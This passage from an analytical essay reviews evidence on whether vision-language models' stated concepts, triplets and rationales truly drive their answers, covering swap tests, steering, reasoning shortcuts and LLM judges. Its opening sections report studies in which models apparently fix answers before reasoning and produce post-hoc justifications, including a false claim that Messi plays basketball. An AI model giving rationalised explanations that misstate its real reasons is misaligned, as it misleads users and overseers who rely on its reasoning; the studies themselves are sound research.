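A strict bottleneck controls how the model gets from the triplets to the answer, but not how it selects the triplets. Yamaguchi and Nishida's model receives both the image and the question when it selects them. The prompt instructs it to score each relation by its "contribution to constructing the final answer", which encourages the model to form an answer before scoring.

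A model could answer "pancake" because of a learned bias and then select true triplets that imply "pancake". The triplets would not show the reader that the model never checked whether the bacon was closer to the fork.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found signs of such early answers in five small text-only models. They gave the models yes-or-no questions and took an internal vector from the last token before the reasoning began. They measured how well this vector separated the questions the model would later answer "yes" from those it would answer "no", on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The scores were at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 for sports. They were lower for logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, where written reasoning improved accuracy the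 most.

When Cox and colleagues pushed the models' internal vectors towards the opposite answer, the answer often flipped, and the reasoning sometimes changed to match. One model's reasoning supported the new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

Such a probe may detect the next word rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, using the vector just before a model first named a wrong candidate. With Qwen3.5-4B, their probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, which is close to chance. This is a good reason to distrust probes placed in the middle of the reasoning. It matters less for Cox and colleagues' result, because their vector comes from a point where the next word starts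 the reasoning rather than giving an answer. Han and colleagues also found the reverse for Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge exam questions, where the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate.

Other experiments suggest that written reasoning often does affect the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped a model after each reasoning step and asked for its answer. The answer was rarely available early on (under 5% by the paper's measure) and developed over the intermediate steps. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) placed one false statement about the image at the start of the reasoning of ten vision-language models, while keeping the image available throughout. On photographs of natural scenes that the models could interpret correctly unaided, the models recovered from the false statement only 50% of the time, compared with 94% accuracy after a statement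 with no content.

These findings are compatible with a model settling on its answer early, because a model can change an answer it has already formed. In Cox and colleagues' anachronism task, the models hardly needed written reasoning, but replacing that reasoning with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. So a model's dependence on its triplets doesn't show that it chose them before settling on the answer.

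The best remedy is to write the concepts before revealing the question. Cagliyan and colleagues' captioning model receives the same instructions for every image in a dataset, so it can't select facts to suit a particular question. It could still easily predict from a photograph of a bird that the question will be about the species. The disadvantage of this remedy is that the concepts must cover whatever anyone might ask.

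### Details that no concept supports

Even behind a strict bottleneck, a language model can add likely details, such as syrup on the pancake. Yamaguchi and Nishida's experiments suggest how much a model can do without support from the concepts. When they replaced the triplets with random ones, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 12.4% of the GQA questions correctly without access to the image, and 24.1% with random lists of separate concepts. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, and the figures for Gemma3-12B were below 1%. But where the random concepts had nothing to do with the scene, a correct answer had to come from the question and what the model already knew.

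Testing whether a detail depends on the concepts won't always reveal the problem. Suppose the probability of "syrup" is 0.40 with the pancake triplet and 0.05 without any triplets. The word depends on the triplet, but syrup is not in the triplet. A reader therefore has to check whether each claim follows from the concepts, as well as whether the concepts influenced it.

The best argument for a strict bottleneck here is that a short list of concepts makes this check practical. If the generator also sees the image, the list can't show where an unlisted detail, such as the blue plate, came from. The image's influence may also fade as the text gets longer. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that one model's attention to the image declined markedly as its reasoning progressed.

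Background knowledge can also get into the concepts. Srivastava and colleagues found "loud music" among the concepts a language model proposed for classifying images, and Cagliyan and colleagues note bird concepts about diet and breeding range. A classifier may give such a concept a high score because the concept is associated with the correct class, even though no photograph could show it. Srivastava and colleagues' detector filters out many of these by keeping only the concepts it finds somewhere in the training images.

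### Right answers from wrong concepts

A model can also learn the wrong meaning for a concept and still give the right answer every time. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a model is given photographs of a table and reports two concepts, "cup on the left" and "cup on the right". A fixed rule then uses them to determine whether there is exactly one cup, and training checks only that answer.

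| Cups on the table | Model's concepts | Answer to "Exactly one?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | left and right | No |
| Left only | right only | Yes |
| Right only | left only | Yes |
| Left and right | none | No |

The model gives the correct answer every time even though every concept it predicts is false. It has learned to predict a cup wherever there isn't one, and because its training error is already zero, more photographs of the same kind won't correct this.

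The general result follows from counting. Let f be the fixed rule and S the set of concept combinations that occur in training. Suppose a model replaces each true combination c with another combination α(c). Its answers are all correct if f(α(c)) = f(c) for every c in S. Each combination can therefore stand for any combination that has the same answer, and the number of replacements that fit the training data perfectly is

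∏_{c ∈ S} (number of combinations c′ with f(c′) = f(c))

In the cup example, each of the four combinations shares its answer with one other, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 perfect solutions, only one of which has the intended meaning. If the network has to detect each cup separately from its own half of the image, only the correct solution and the reversed one in the table remain. If the rule is also learned, the problem is worse, because the rule can adapt to any reversible renaming of the concepts.

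Asking more questions about the same concepts helps. If training also checks whether there are two cups, the 16 solutions fall to 4, and with separate detection only the correct one is left. This may partly explain why Mao and colleagues' system learned sensible concepts from answers alone, since its questions used the same few concepts in many ways.

Labelling some of the concepts is a more reliable fix. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) have experts label a small share of the images, then spread those labels to other images according to how similar their vectors are in a vision-language model. Even with only 1% of the data labelled, the concepts were more accurate than those from methods that rely on a vision-language model's labels alone. In the cup example with separate detection, one labelled photograph would rule out the reversed solution.

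A pretrained text generator offers some protection against misleading concept names, because it has already learned what the words mean. If the concept layer outputs (waffle, is on, plate) for a pancake, the generated text will probably mention a waffle, and a reader can see the mistake. Short answers offer less protection. If the question is whether there is food on the plate, the same false triplet leads to a correct "yes", and a reader can find the error only by comparing the triplet with the photograph.

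## Does the text change when the concepts are changed?

A triplet can match the photograph even if the model did not use it. In 2025, Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a crude test for such use by giving models the scene graph of a different picture.

### A scene graph from the wrong picture

Two sizes of the open model Gemma-3 each wrote scene graphs for the images in GQA. The researchers then replaced each graph with one that the same model had written for another, randomly chosen image and question. The model then answered the original question with or without the image.

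| Input besides the question | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 40.00% | 45.34% |
| Image and its own graph | 44.54% | 44.50% |
| Image and another image's graph | 44.35% | 44.30% |
| Its own graph only | 43.35% | 44.23% |
| Another image's graph only | 19.05% | 10.25% |

The larger model can use a scene graph. The right graph alone gave it nearly the same accuracy as the image alone, and the wrong graph alone cut its accuracy by three quarters. When it also had the image, it was equally accurate with either graph. Prose descriptions gave the same pattern. With the image, accuracy was 41.76% for the right description and 41.75% for the wrong one. Without the image, it was 37.87% and 16.21%. Adding the right graph to the image raised the smaller model's accuracy by over four points, but adding the wrong graph raised it almost as much, so the gain can't have come from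 the graph's content.

The models may have good reason to ignore these graphs. A graph of a tennis match is irrelevant to a photograph of breakfast, and the model's own graph may add nothing to what it already gets from the image. A graph from a stronger model is a fairer test because it should contain things the smaller model missed. The researchers tried this with graphs from GPT-4 and tested two more models. They also ran every case with their decoding method, which multiplies a prediction from the image by one from the graph.

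| Model | How it combines image and graph | Own graph | GPT-4's graph | Another image's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | One prompt | 44.54% | 45.79% | 44.35% |
| | Product | 45.87% | 48.93% | 39.36% |
| Gemma-3-12B | One prompt | 44.50% | 45.61% | 44.30% |
| | Product | 47.50% | 50.04% | 43.29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | One prompt | 46.69% | 50.85% | 51.76% |
| | Product | 61.92% | 63.11% | 41.74% |
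| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | One prompt | 60.43% | 57.84% | 60.91% |
| | Product | 65.91% | 67.88% | 58.70% |

In a single prompt, better graphs raised the accuracy of the two Gemma models by little more than a point. The four models didn't all ignore the graphs, though. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored five points higher with an irrelevant graph than with its own, so the graphs affected its answers, but not in line with the graphs' quality.

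With the product, better graphs gave higher accuracy in every model. With the wrong graphs, every model scored lower than it did with the image alone, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 19 points lower. This happens because text that is made to depend on the concepts also depends on them when they are wrong. The researchers had tuned the weight on the graph using each model's own graphs and did not retune it for the swaps.

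A model may ignore an irrelevant graph but still follow information that is plausible but false, so swapping in a random graph can't reveal this weakness. The models that Lyu, Shi and Wang tested often followed such information.

### The attention measurements

The attention measurements that Yamaguchi and colleagues made inside Gemma-3-12B, in which the image outweighed the rationale, fit the swap test. In a layer's attention step, the size of the contribution from position j to position i is

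‖ αᵢⱼ zⱼ W ‖

where zⱼ is the vector at position j, W is a learned matrix that transforms it, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, which sets how much of it position i takes in. They averaged these sizes over the tokens of the answer and expressed them as percentages for each type of input. They used the 15th block of the network because earlier research had found that models combine vision and language mainly in the middle layers.

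These measurements are weaker evidence than the swap test. The size of a contribution does not show which word it made more likely, and other layers may behave differently. If the image comes before the rationale in the prompt, the vectors for the rationale's words will also contain information from the image, so some of the contribution credited to the rationale would come from the image.

### Better and random triplets

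Yamaguchi and Nishida repeated the swap in 2026 with their triplet method, whose second stage does not receive the image. They replaced each model's triplets first with ones from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then with random ones from Gemini's set. For comparison, they made the same replacements with a list of separate concepts, also without the image, and with ordinary chain-of-thought, which keeps the image.

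| Model | Method | Own rationale | Gemini's | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Triplets | 54.98% | 59.34% | 12.39% |
| | Separate concepts | 46.73% | 48.16% | 24.06% |
| | Chain-of-thought | 51.96% | 55.73% | 26.10% |
| Gemma3-12B | Triplets | 17.42% | 21.29% | 0.58% |
| | Separate concepts | 12.61% | 20.51% | 0.80% |
| | Chain-of-thought | 24.64% | 38.78% | 4.50% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Triplets | 48.03% | 48.82% | 11.80% |
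| | Separate concepts | 45.76% | 46.95% | 21.55% |
| | Chain-of-thought | 54.56% | 56.81% | 32.64% |

Better triplets helped all three models, though InternVL3.5-8B gained less than a point. Random triplets cut each model's accuracy by at least three quarters.

The paper describes chain-of-thought as having low sensitivity to random rationales. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where chain-of-thought accuracy fell by half on Qwen3-VL-8B and by four fifths on Gemma3-12B. The Gemma3-12B drop also conflicts with the 2025 test, in which the same model scored equally well with the right and the wrong description as long as it had the image.

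The prompts may explain the difference. In 2025 the rationales were descriptions and scene graphs. In 2026 the chain-of-thought prompt called for the detailed reasoning needed to output the answer, and reasoning taken from another question probably supports that question's answer. A model might ignore an irrelevant description but still adopt a conclusion stated in the rationale. Whether a model with the image ignores its rationale seems to depend heavily on the kind of rationale. But the random rationales in 2026 also came from a stronger model, so the prompts are not the only difference between the two tests.

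The swap tests in these two studies used six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters each. The much larger models that most people use may behave differently.

### What a fall in accuracy shows

The fall is predictable for a strict bottleneck, because the second stage doesn't see the image and can only guess when the triplets are random. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

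The size of the drop in accuracy also doesn't measure how much a model depends on its concepts. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the method with separate concepts lost 22.7 points and chain-of-thought lost 25.9, even though only chain-of-thought could still use the image. The method with separate concepts lost less because its concepts had been contributing less, since the model could answer 24% of the questions even with irrelevant concepts.

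Accuracy also doesn't show what the model answered instead. Suppose the borrowed triplets describe a tennis match and the question is about food on a plate. The model might answer "racket" or say that it cannot tell. GQA marks both as wrong, although only "racket" follows the borrowed triplets. It would be more informative to change "pancake" to "waffle" in a single triplet and count how often the answer becomes "waffle", because it would be clear when the answer had not followed the change.

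### One triplet at a time

A swap that replaces all the triplets at once cannot show that each one mattered as much as its importance score suggests. The breakfast example shows how far apart the two can be. The invented probabilities from earlier gave "pancake" a final probability of 0.75 and "butter" 0.25. Taking logarithms of the product splits the preference for "pancake" into one term per triplet:

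log [ p̂(pancake) / p̂(butter) ] = Σₖ wₖ log [ pₖ(pancake) / pₖ(butter) ]

pₖ is the prediction from triplet k alone, and wₖ is that triplet's weight. The last column gives the probability of "pancake" after deleting that triplet and recalculating the weights of the other two.

| Triplet | Importance score | Contribution to "pancake" | "pancake" without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (pancake, is located near, fork) | 0.95 | +0.77 | 0.63 |
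| (pancake, is on, plate) | 0.90 | +0.46 | 0.72 |
| (pancake, has on top, butter) | 0.85 | −0.13 | 0.86 |

The third triplet has almost the same importance score as the others, but it counted against the answer. The first contributed about 1.7 times as much as the second, although their scores differ by only 0.05. The score sets a triplet's weight, but the contribution also depends on how strongly the triplet favours one word over another. A score of 0.85 therefore does not mean that a triplet was nearly as important a reason for the answer as a higher-scoring one.

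The answer stays "pancake" whichever triplet is missing, so an experimenter who deleted them one by one and looked only at the final answer would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Looking at the probabilities avoids this mistake. With the product of experts, this requires no further runs of the model, because the program has already computed every term. Yamaguchi and Nishida also shuffled the scores among the triplets. Their test shows how accuracy changes when the weights change, but it doesn't show whether the original scores matched the triplets' contributions.

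### Adding a phrase to a caption

Cagliyan and colleagues came closer to testing a definite prediction. Their classifier takes only captions as input. They selected test images from the 20 classes it most often got wrong, added the top-ranked concept of the correct class to every caption, and reran the classifier without retraining it.

| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
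| CIFAR-100 (small everyday images) | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

The added words moved the classifier in the intended direction, with gains of 12 to 14 points. The paper presents this as human intervention, but the procedure uses the true label to choose the phrase, and a person using the system would not have that label. It picks the phrase that best supports the label in the classifier's training captions, whether or not the photograph shows the feature. This is closer to giving a hint than correcting an error. Even with the hint, the classifier got 44.5% of the bird images wrong.

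The paper reports no control in which the added phrase belongs to a wrong class. If such a phrase turned correct answers into wrong ones at a similar rate, the classifier would be following its captions closely but would also be easy to mislead. Because the output is a label, the result is also weak evidence of how an added phrase would affect a whole paragraph.

### Steering a blank image

With sparse autoencoders, the equivalent of editing a triplet is steering, which means setting a unit's value by hand to push the text towards that unit's concept. Kulkarni and colleagues steered each of the 65,536 units in their original autoencoder for LLaVA-1.5-7B, using a blank white image and a one-word answer. The table groups the units by whether they score above or below average on steering and on how well their names fit.

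| | Steers the answer well | Steers it weakly |
|---|---|---|
| Name fits well | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| Name fits poorly | 25.03% | 36.26% |

These figures show that a well-fitting name is only a weak sign that a unit can control the answer. Of the units whose names fit well, 49% steered the answer better than average, compared with 41% of those whose names fit poorly. Because the dividing lines are averages, the figures do not mean that only 19% of units work. A version of LLaVA with a different image encoder and language model gave similar proportions.

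A unit's name describes what activates it, whereas steering tests how the rest of the model uses its output. A unit can respond reliably to bread even if the language model barely uses the unit's output.

The improved version, which deletes poor units and adds concepts from a list, raised the average similarity on the blank image from 0.203 to 0.250, on a scale where an identical word scores 1. On the second LLaVA model, the average rose only from 0.177 to 0.189.

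| Units | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| All original units | 0.203 |
| Units they deleted | 0.162 |
| Units they kept | 0.252 |
| Concepts they added | 0.219 |

The whole improvement in the average comes from deleting the weak units, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose which units to keep partly by their steering scores. The added concepts steer slightly worse than the kept units but better than the original average, and they give users control over concepts that the kept units did not cover. Results vary a lot between concepts. Turning up "mansion" or "trees" produced exactly those words, but turning up "canine" produced "computer" and turning up "paper clip" produced "pole".

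A blank image is the easiest case for steering because it contains nothing that competes with the chosen concept. Success there shows that a unit can influence the text when forced to a high value, but not that it influenced the caption of a real photograph, where its value may be far lower.

### Steering a caption

The captioning system of Wittenmayer and colleagues allows a more realistic test because its language model, Gemma-2-2B, receives only vectors rebuilt from named concepts. In their example, a photograph shows a cake and a drink. Removing the "cake" concept removes the cake from the caption but leaves the drink, and removing "drink" does the reverse. It matters that the other object remains, because an edit that damaged the caption in general could also remove the cake but would probably not leave the drink.

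An example can show that such selective control is possible, but not how often it works. Control may be harder when concepts overlap. A photograph of a cake could also activate units for frosting, dessert or birthdays, and the language model might still infer a cake from those if the cake unit were switched off.

Khayatan and colleagues (2025) match the concepts in a multimodal model before and after further training, and compute a vector for how each one shifted. Adding these vectors to the original model's internal vectors approximately recovers the retrained model's concepts without any training. They also use the same kind of vector to change a model's answers. These changes show the effect of adding a direction to the model's internal vectors. Testing whether the model relied on that direction for its ordinary answers would require removing it.

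### Correcting medical errors

People who want to correct a model by changing its concepts need the change to fix mistakes and leave correct answers alone. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this with Steerling-8B, a text-only model from Guide Labs that has 33,732 named concepts. The model read short descriptions of patients and wrote advice, and a program searched the advice for words indicating urgency. The main comparison used 200 cases written by a physician, 132 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model caught 47 of the hazards and missed 85.

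For each case, the researchers set the 20 concepts most closely associated with its type of hazard to fixed values between 0 and 1. They also tried high values typical of the cases the model had caught, and changed randomly chosen concepts as a control.

| Change | Missed hazards it now caught (of 85) | Caught hazards it now missed (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high typical values | 19 | 24 |
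| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

Every version lost more correct detections than it gained. Of the five fixed values, zero worked best for the hazard concepts, the opposite of what you would expect from their names. Random concepts did about as well, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.84).

Basu and colleagues explain this by the concept layer being barely active. Almost all of its values (99.92%) were below 0.01, and the values of the hazard concepts differed by only 0.002 on average between caught and missed cases. The information about danger presumably reached the text without passing through the concept layer.

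But more than half of the correct detections disappeared when 20 values were set to zero, which should have changed very little if the values were already almost zero. Chance may account for much of this. The researchers generated the baseline answers by random sampling, so a tiny change early in a text could lead to quite different advice. A model that caught 36% of hazards and answered every case afresh would catch about 30 of the 85 it had missed and lose about 30 of the 47 it had caught. Editing random concepts gave similar figures, 26 and 29. A second run without edits would show how much of the change was due to chance. Either way, the experiment gives no sign that editing the hazard concepts had the effect their names imply.

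Steering did work in the text generator that Sun and colleagues built, but they had trained its unnamed units not to carry the topic.

The medical study also tried other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, a text-only model without a concept layer. Setting 20 hazard-related units of a sparse autoencoder to the levels typical of caught cases changed none of the model's classifications on the hazard cases. However, the autoencoder was poor. The researchers had trained it on only 62,662 vectors, all from the study's own 400 cases, and it needed an average of 1,455 active units to represent each vector.

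The most successful method used no named concepts. The researchers subtracted the model's average internal vector for hazards it missed from its average for hazards it caught, then added the difference to the model's vectors at a strength of 10. This corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. Because the difference vector has no name, a doctor can't check it against the patient's case, and the advice can improve without anyone learning what the model had overlooked.

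## Are the named concepts true of the image?

Text can depend completely on its named concepts and still be false, for example when a model mistakes a pancake for a waffle and produces the triplet (waffle, is on, plate). Editing the triplet tests whether the text depends on the concepts, but not whether the concepts are true of the image.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining image classifiers. A language model proposes 25 visual concepts for each class, such as "maple neck" for an electric guitar. CLIP scores how well each concept fits each location in the image, and the method then finds a direction in the classifier's own vectors to match each concept. To check the result, the researchers delete the most important concepts and measure how far the classifier's performance falls. This test doesn't measure whether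 the names are right, because concepts can do well on it without having names. The method scored 0.902 on ImageNet, where higher is better, while an earlier method called FACE scored 0.939 with unnamed concepts.

### Is the concept in the right place?

Wittenmayer and colleagues checked the location of CFM's concepts against images in which people had outlined regions, such as the parts of an animal or a stretch of grass. For a concept c and an outlined region l, they computed

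IoU(c, l) = (pixels in both) / (pixels in at least one)

Suppose a wheel covers 100 pixels and a concept is active on 120, of which 70 lie on the wheel. The overlap is 70 / (100 + 120 − 70), or 47%. A method's score is the highest overlap any concept has with each outlined region, averaged over all regions. CFM scored 44.3% on a collection of labelled object parts and 44.5% on one of everyday scenes. PatchSAE, an earlier sparse autoencoder that also works patch by patch, scored 32.2% and 34.6%.

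This locality score does not depend on the concepts' names, and it uses whichever concept matches best in each image, so one concept could match the wheel in the first photograph and an unrelated concept could match it in the second. A stricter measure, consistency, requires the same concept to match a given type of part across all the images. An image scores zero if only the concept or only the part is present. Variants of CFM trained on ImageNet show that the two measures can behave very differently on object parts.

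| Variant | Locality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 12 active units per patch | 43.4% | 15.4% |
| 6 active units | 39.9% | 16.0% |
| 128 active units | 50.2% | 13.1% |
| Plain autoencoder with a sparsity penalty | 48.0% | 2.8% |

The plain autoencoder beats the standard version on locality, although hardly any of its units respond to the same part across images. Increasing the number of active units also raises locality, probably because each region then has more candidates to match. Even the standard version's consistency looks low, perhaps partly because its units are finer than the annotators' categories. For example, a unit for bicycle wheels misses car wheels.

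A concept can also activate in the right place because of evidence elsewhere in the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested whether predicted concepts depend on the relevant part of the image and found widespread failures. More varied training data and smaller networks only partly helped. Correlated concepts make the problem more likely. If a bird's wing colour always goes with its beak shape, a network can predict the beak shape from the wing.

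### Does the name fit?

Wittenmayer and colleagues hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether people see a common theme in CFM's units. They put each of about 1,000 questions to five people. Each question showed the five images that activated a unit most, with maps of where the unit was active. The researchers mixed in 92 fake units made of unrelated images and dropped any participant who rated one of these above 3 out of 5. Annotators rated more than half of the units mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of annotators gave a rating of at least "somewhat consistent".

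These ratings cover only the images, and a unit can respond reliably to one thing but still have the wrong name. They also cover only each unit's strongest activations. A caption draws on thousands of weaker activations, which could be less clear.

In a second task, annotators wrote their own label of one or two words for each unit. The researchers then compared these labels with CFM's automatic names, using a language model that gives similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings. The automatic names were closer to the human labels than names drawn at random from CFM's list (p < 10⁻¹⁵). But this is a very weak test, because near misses such as "accessory fruit" and "baking dish", which the researchers list, could easily beat a random name and still mislead a reader. The researchers also found units for shapes or textures that have no everyday word, one of which CFM named "pigs knuckles".

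They came closest to testing truth directly when they showed GPT-5-mini a photograph and asked whether it contained each of the ten top-ranked concepts. CFM's names were present 42.8 percentage points more often than random names from its own list. The advantage was 20.4 points for *Discover-then-Name* and 26.2 for another nested autoencoder. The comparison with random names is sensible because a list full of common objects would score some hits by luck. However, they asked only if there was "anything in the image that looks like the concept", so a unit called "fork" that was active on the plate would pass as long as there was a fork somewhere in the photograph.

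They also used GPT-5.5 to check 1,000 of CFM's pairs of parent and child concepts, such as "ship" and "sailboat". The judge found both concepts coherent in 727 pairs and a clear direction in 376. It agreed with CFM on 300 of those 376, which gives the reported accuracy of 80%. For the other 624 pairs, it neither confirmed nor contradicted the relation.

### How many concepts does a dictionary cover?

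If a dictionary has no unit for pancakes, a pancake will either go unmentioned or appear under some other name. Kulkarni and colleagues measured these gaps in their original autoencoder, which has 65,536 units. They gave every unit the best-fitting name from a list and counted how many names on the list they had used.

| List of concepts | Length | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Visual concepts from the Broden dataset | 1,197 | 96.3% |
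| Concepts used by VLG-CBM | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| Common English words (short list) | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| Concepts from the DECIDER benchmark | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words (long list) | 20,000 | 28.0% |

The autoencoder was trained on ImageNet, but it still missed 27% to 45% of the concepts in the second and fourth lists, which are related to ImageNet. A large dictionary doesn't guarantee a variety of names. With the longest list, the 65,536 units shared 5,596 names, or about 12 units per name.

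The 28.0% makes the result look worse than it is, because many common English words don't describe anything visible, and a unit named "sofa" can't also count towards its synonym "couch". The 96.3% is probably too high, because every unit has to take a name from the list, so a concept can count as found even if the unit given its name fits it badly.

### Naming an object that someone has already located

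Many systems have a vision-language model name what it sees instead of using the dictionary. *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations* (Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on this task without training them for it. The researchers cut out each region that people had already marked, enlarged it to a standard size and asked for a one-word label. On PASCAL-Part, which has 20 types of object and 89 types of part, the model chose from a list. ADE20K has about 3,000 labels, too many for the prompt, so the model answered freely and a program matched its word to the most similar label.

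| Model | PASCAL-Part objects | PASCAL-Part parts | ADE20K objects | ADE20K parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 (7B) | 62.2% | 15.5% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 79.2% | 37.7% | 14.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 81.0% | 41.5% | 19.3% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | 88.6% | 51.1% | 26.6% | 43.7% |

The object accuracy of 62% to 88% in the paper's summary applies only to PASCAL-Part. On ADE20K, the best model matched about a quarter of the objects. Some of the "errors" there must be reasonable answers, because only exact matches count and the program can pick the wrong one of two similar labels. Even so, the lower accuracy suggests that a short list of options accounts for much of the accuracy on PASCAL-Part. A model describing a photograph freely has no such list and also has to find the objects itself.

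The paper counts an answer as a hallucination only if it was not on the list of labels or broke the format, so calling a sheep a cow doesn't count. By this definition, Qwen2.5-VL's hallucination rate on PASCAL-Part objects is only 0.08%. But it mislabelled or failed to label 11.4% of the objects and answered "unknown" for just 0.8%, so in roughly one case in ten it gave a valid label that was wrong, with nothing to warn a reader. For parts, the figure was over 40%. Much larger models would probably do better.

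### False objects and false relations

A separate concept makes one claim about the image, while a triplet makes three. If a model gets the subject right with probability p₁, the predicate with p₂ and the object with p₃, and the errors are independent, the whole triplet is true with probability

p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If Qwen2.5-VL named each of a triplet's two objects correctly 88.6% of the time, matching its score on PASCAL-Part, and its predicates were always right, 78% (0.886²) of its triplets would be fully correct. If its predicates were right 88.6% of the time too, the figure would be 70%. Real triplets may be more accurate, because a model can limit itself to objects it recognises easily.

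A relation can also be false when every object is real. In the photograph with the bacon by the fork and the pancake across the table, (pancake, is located near, fork) is false even though both objects are present. A program that searches a description for invented objects would miss this error, and so would a judge that checks one concept at a time. Both would therefore miss errors in the relation, which is what triplets add to separate concepts. Relations may also be harder for models to represent. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues decoded words from models' internal vectors, they recovered relations far less often than objects, although they did not measure errors in finished text.

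### Concept labels supplied by another model

Developers who can't afford human annotations often train a concept layer on labels from a vision-language model. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with the reference annotations of three datasets. Each pair of numbers in the table gives precision, which falls when a model reports concepts that are absent from the image, followed by recall, which falls when it misses concepts that are present.

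| Source of labels | Simple 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The detector's labels for birds are nearly as good as the human ones, but the same detector labels computer-drawn shapes very poorly, though a person would find them far easier. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models have learned the colours and shapes but fail because the style of the images is unfamiliar. Good results on one kind of image are therefore weak evidence of good results on another, and someone with no human annotations can't detect the difference. Testing the concept layer against the same model's labels won't reveal the errors, because the layer has learned to reproduce them.

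In their 2026 follow-up, Debole and colleagues scored concept predictions by the chance that a random image with a concept ranks above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On the shapes, a classifier trained on CLIP's labels scored 0.72 for its concepts, compared with 0.99 for one trained on human labels. Their scores on the final task, which used a different measure, were close, at 0.96 and 0.99. The 2025 paper reports a concept score of 0.31 for the CLIP-trained classifier, which would be worse than guessing, so the later figure is easier to believe. On photographs of skin lesions, concepts learned from the detector's labels scored 0.50. The follow-up's hybrid method, which spreads a few human labels to similar images, scored 0.88 on the same photographs with 340 annotated images.

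### Asking a language model to judge

Yamaguchi and Nishida had GPT-5-mini rate rationales from 1 to 5 on three criteria: faithfulness (whether the rationale makes accurate claims about the scene), query-relevance (whether it supports the predicted answer) and coverage (whether it includes the key evidence). With Qwen3-VL-8B on GQA, triplets scored 3.52 for faithfulness, 3.52 for query-relevance and 3.48 for coverage, while lists of separate concepts scored 2.42, 1.08 and 1.44.

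The prompt printed in the paper's appendix has slots for the question, the predicted answer and the rationale, but none for the image. Unless the researchers attached the photograph separately, the judge could only have assessed whether a pancake on a plate was plausible, not whether the pancake was actually there.

The paper's own tests on 100 questions give another reason for doubt. The "faithfulness" score falls when the model reads all its triplets at once or when only their weights change, even though the triplets stay the same.

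| How the model used the same triplets | Correct answers | "Faithfulness" | Query-relevance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 53% | 3.52 | 3.52 | 3.48 |
| Uniform weights | 38% | 3.39 | 3.52 | 3.48 |
| Shuffled weights | 46% | 3.31 | 3.52 | 3.48 |
| All triplets read at once | 59% | 3.05 | 3.52 | 3.48 |

If the score measured only the accuracy of the triplets, all four scores in the column would be 3.52. Some of the differences may be random variation in the judge's marking, but the judge also sees the answer, so the score is better read as a measure of how plausible the triplets look beside it. The score doesn't rise with the number of correct answers either, since the version with the most correct answers scored lowest.

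The query-relevance scores are just as odd, since they are identical to two decimal places in every row. Query-relevance is the only criterion that explicitly concerns the predicted answer, so its scores should change when the answers do. Perhaps the researchers scored it once and reused the result.

Triplets and separate concepts differ by 1.10 points on "faithfulness", more than twice the 0.47 points that the score moved with no change in the triplets. Triplets do seem more convincing to the judge. In the preference test, which used 100 questions from each benchmark, the judge was given two rationales for the same question, in random order, and chose the one with more interpretable information for deriving the answer. Triplets won over 90% of the time for every model and benchmark.

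Yamaguchi and Nishida checked the judge against two human evaluators on 100 GQA questions. The rank correlation for the 1-to-5 scores was 0.70, and the humans agreed with 96% of the preferences. This is good evidence that GPT-5-mini's preferences among explanations match people's. But a reader without the photograph would also prefer the false triplet (waffle, is on, plate) to the single word "pancake", because the triplet answers the question more fully.

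## Do the stated concepts account for the model's own answer?

A reader with the photograph can confirm that there is a pancake on the plate, but can't confirm that the pancake is why the model answered "pancake". Most vision-language models have no concept layer whose contents a researcher could swap or steer. They answer first, then name visible things as their reasons when asked.

### Editing the evidence out of the picture

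Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, treat such an explanation as a prediction that an experiment can prove wrong. If a model cites an oval ball as its evidence for rugby, its output should change when the ball is round. Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about an image and then explains its answer in the same conversation.
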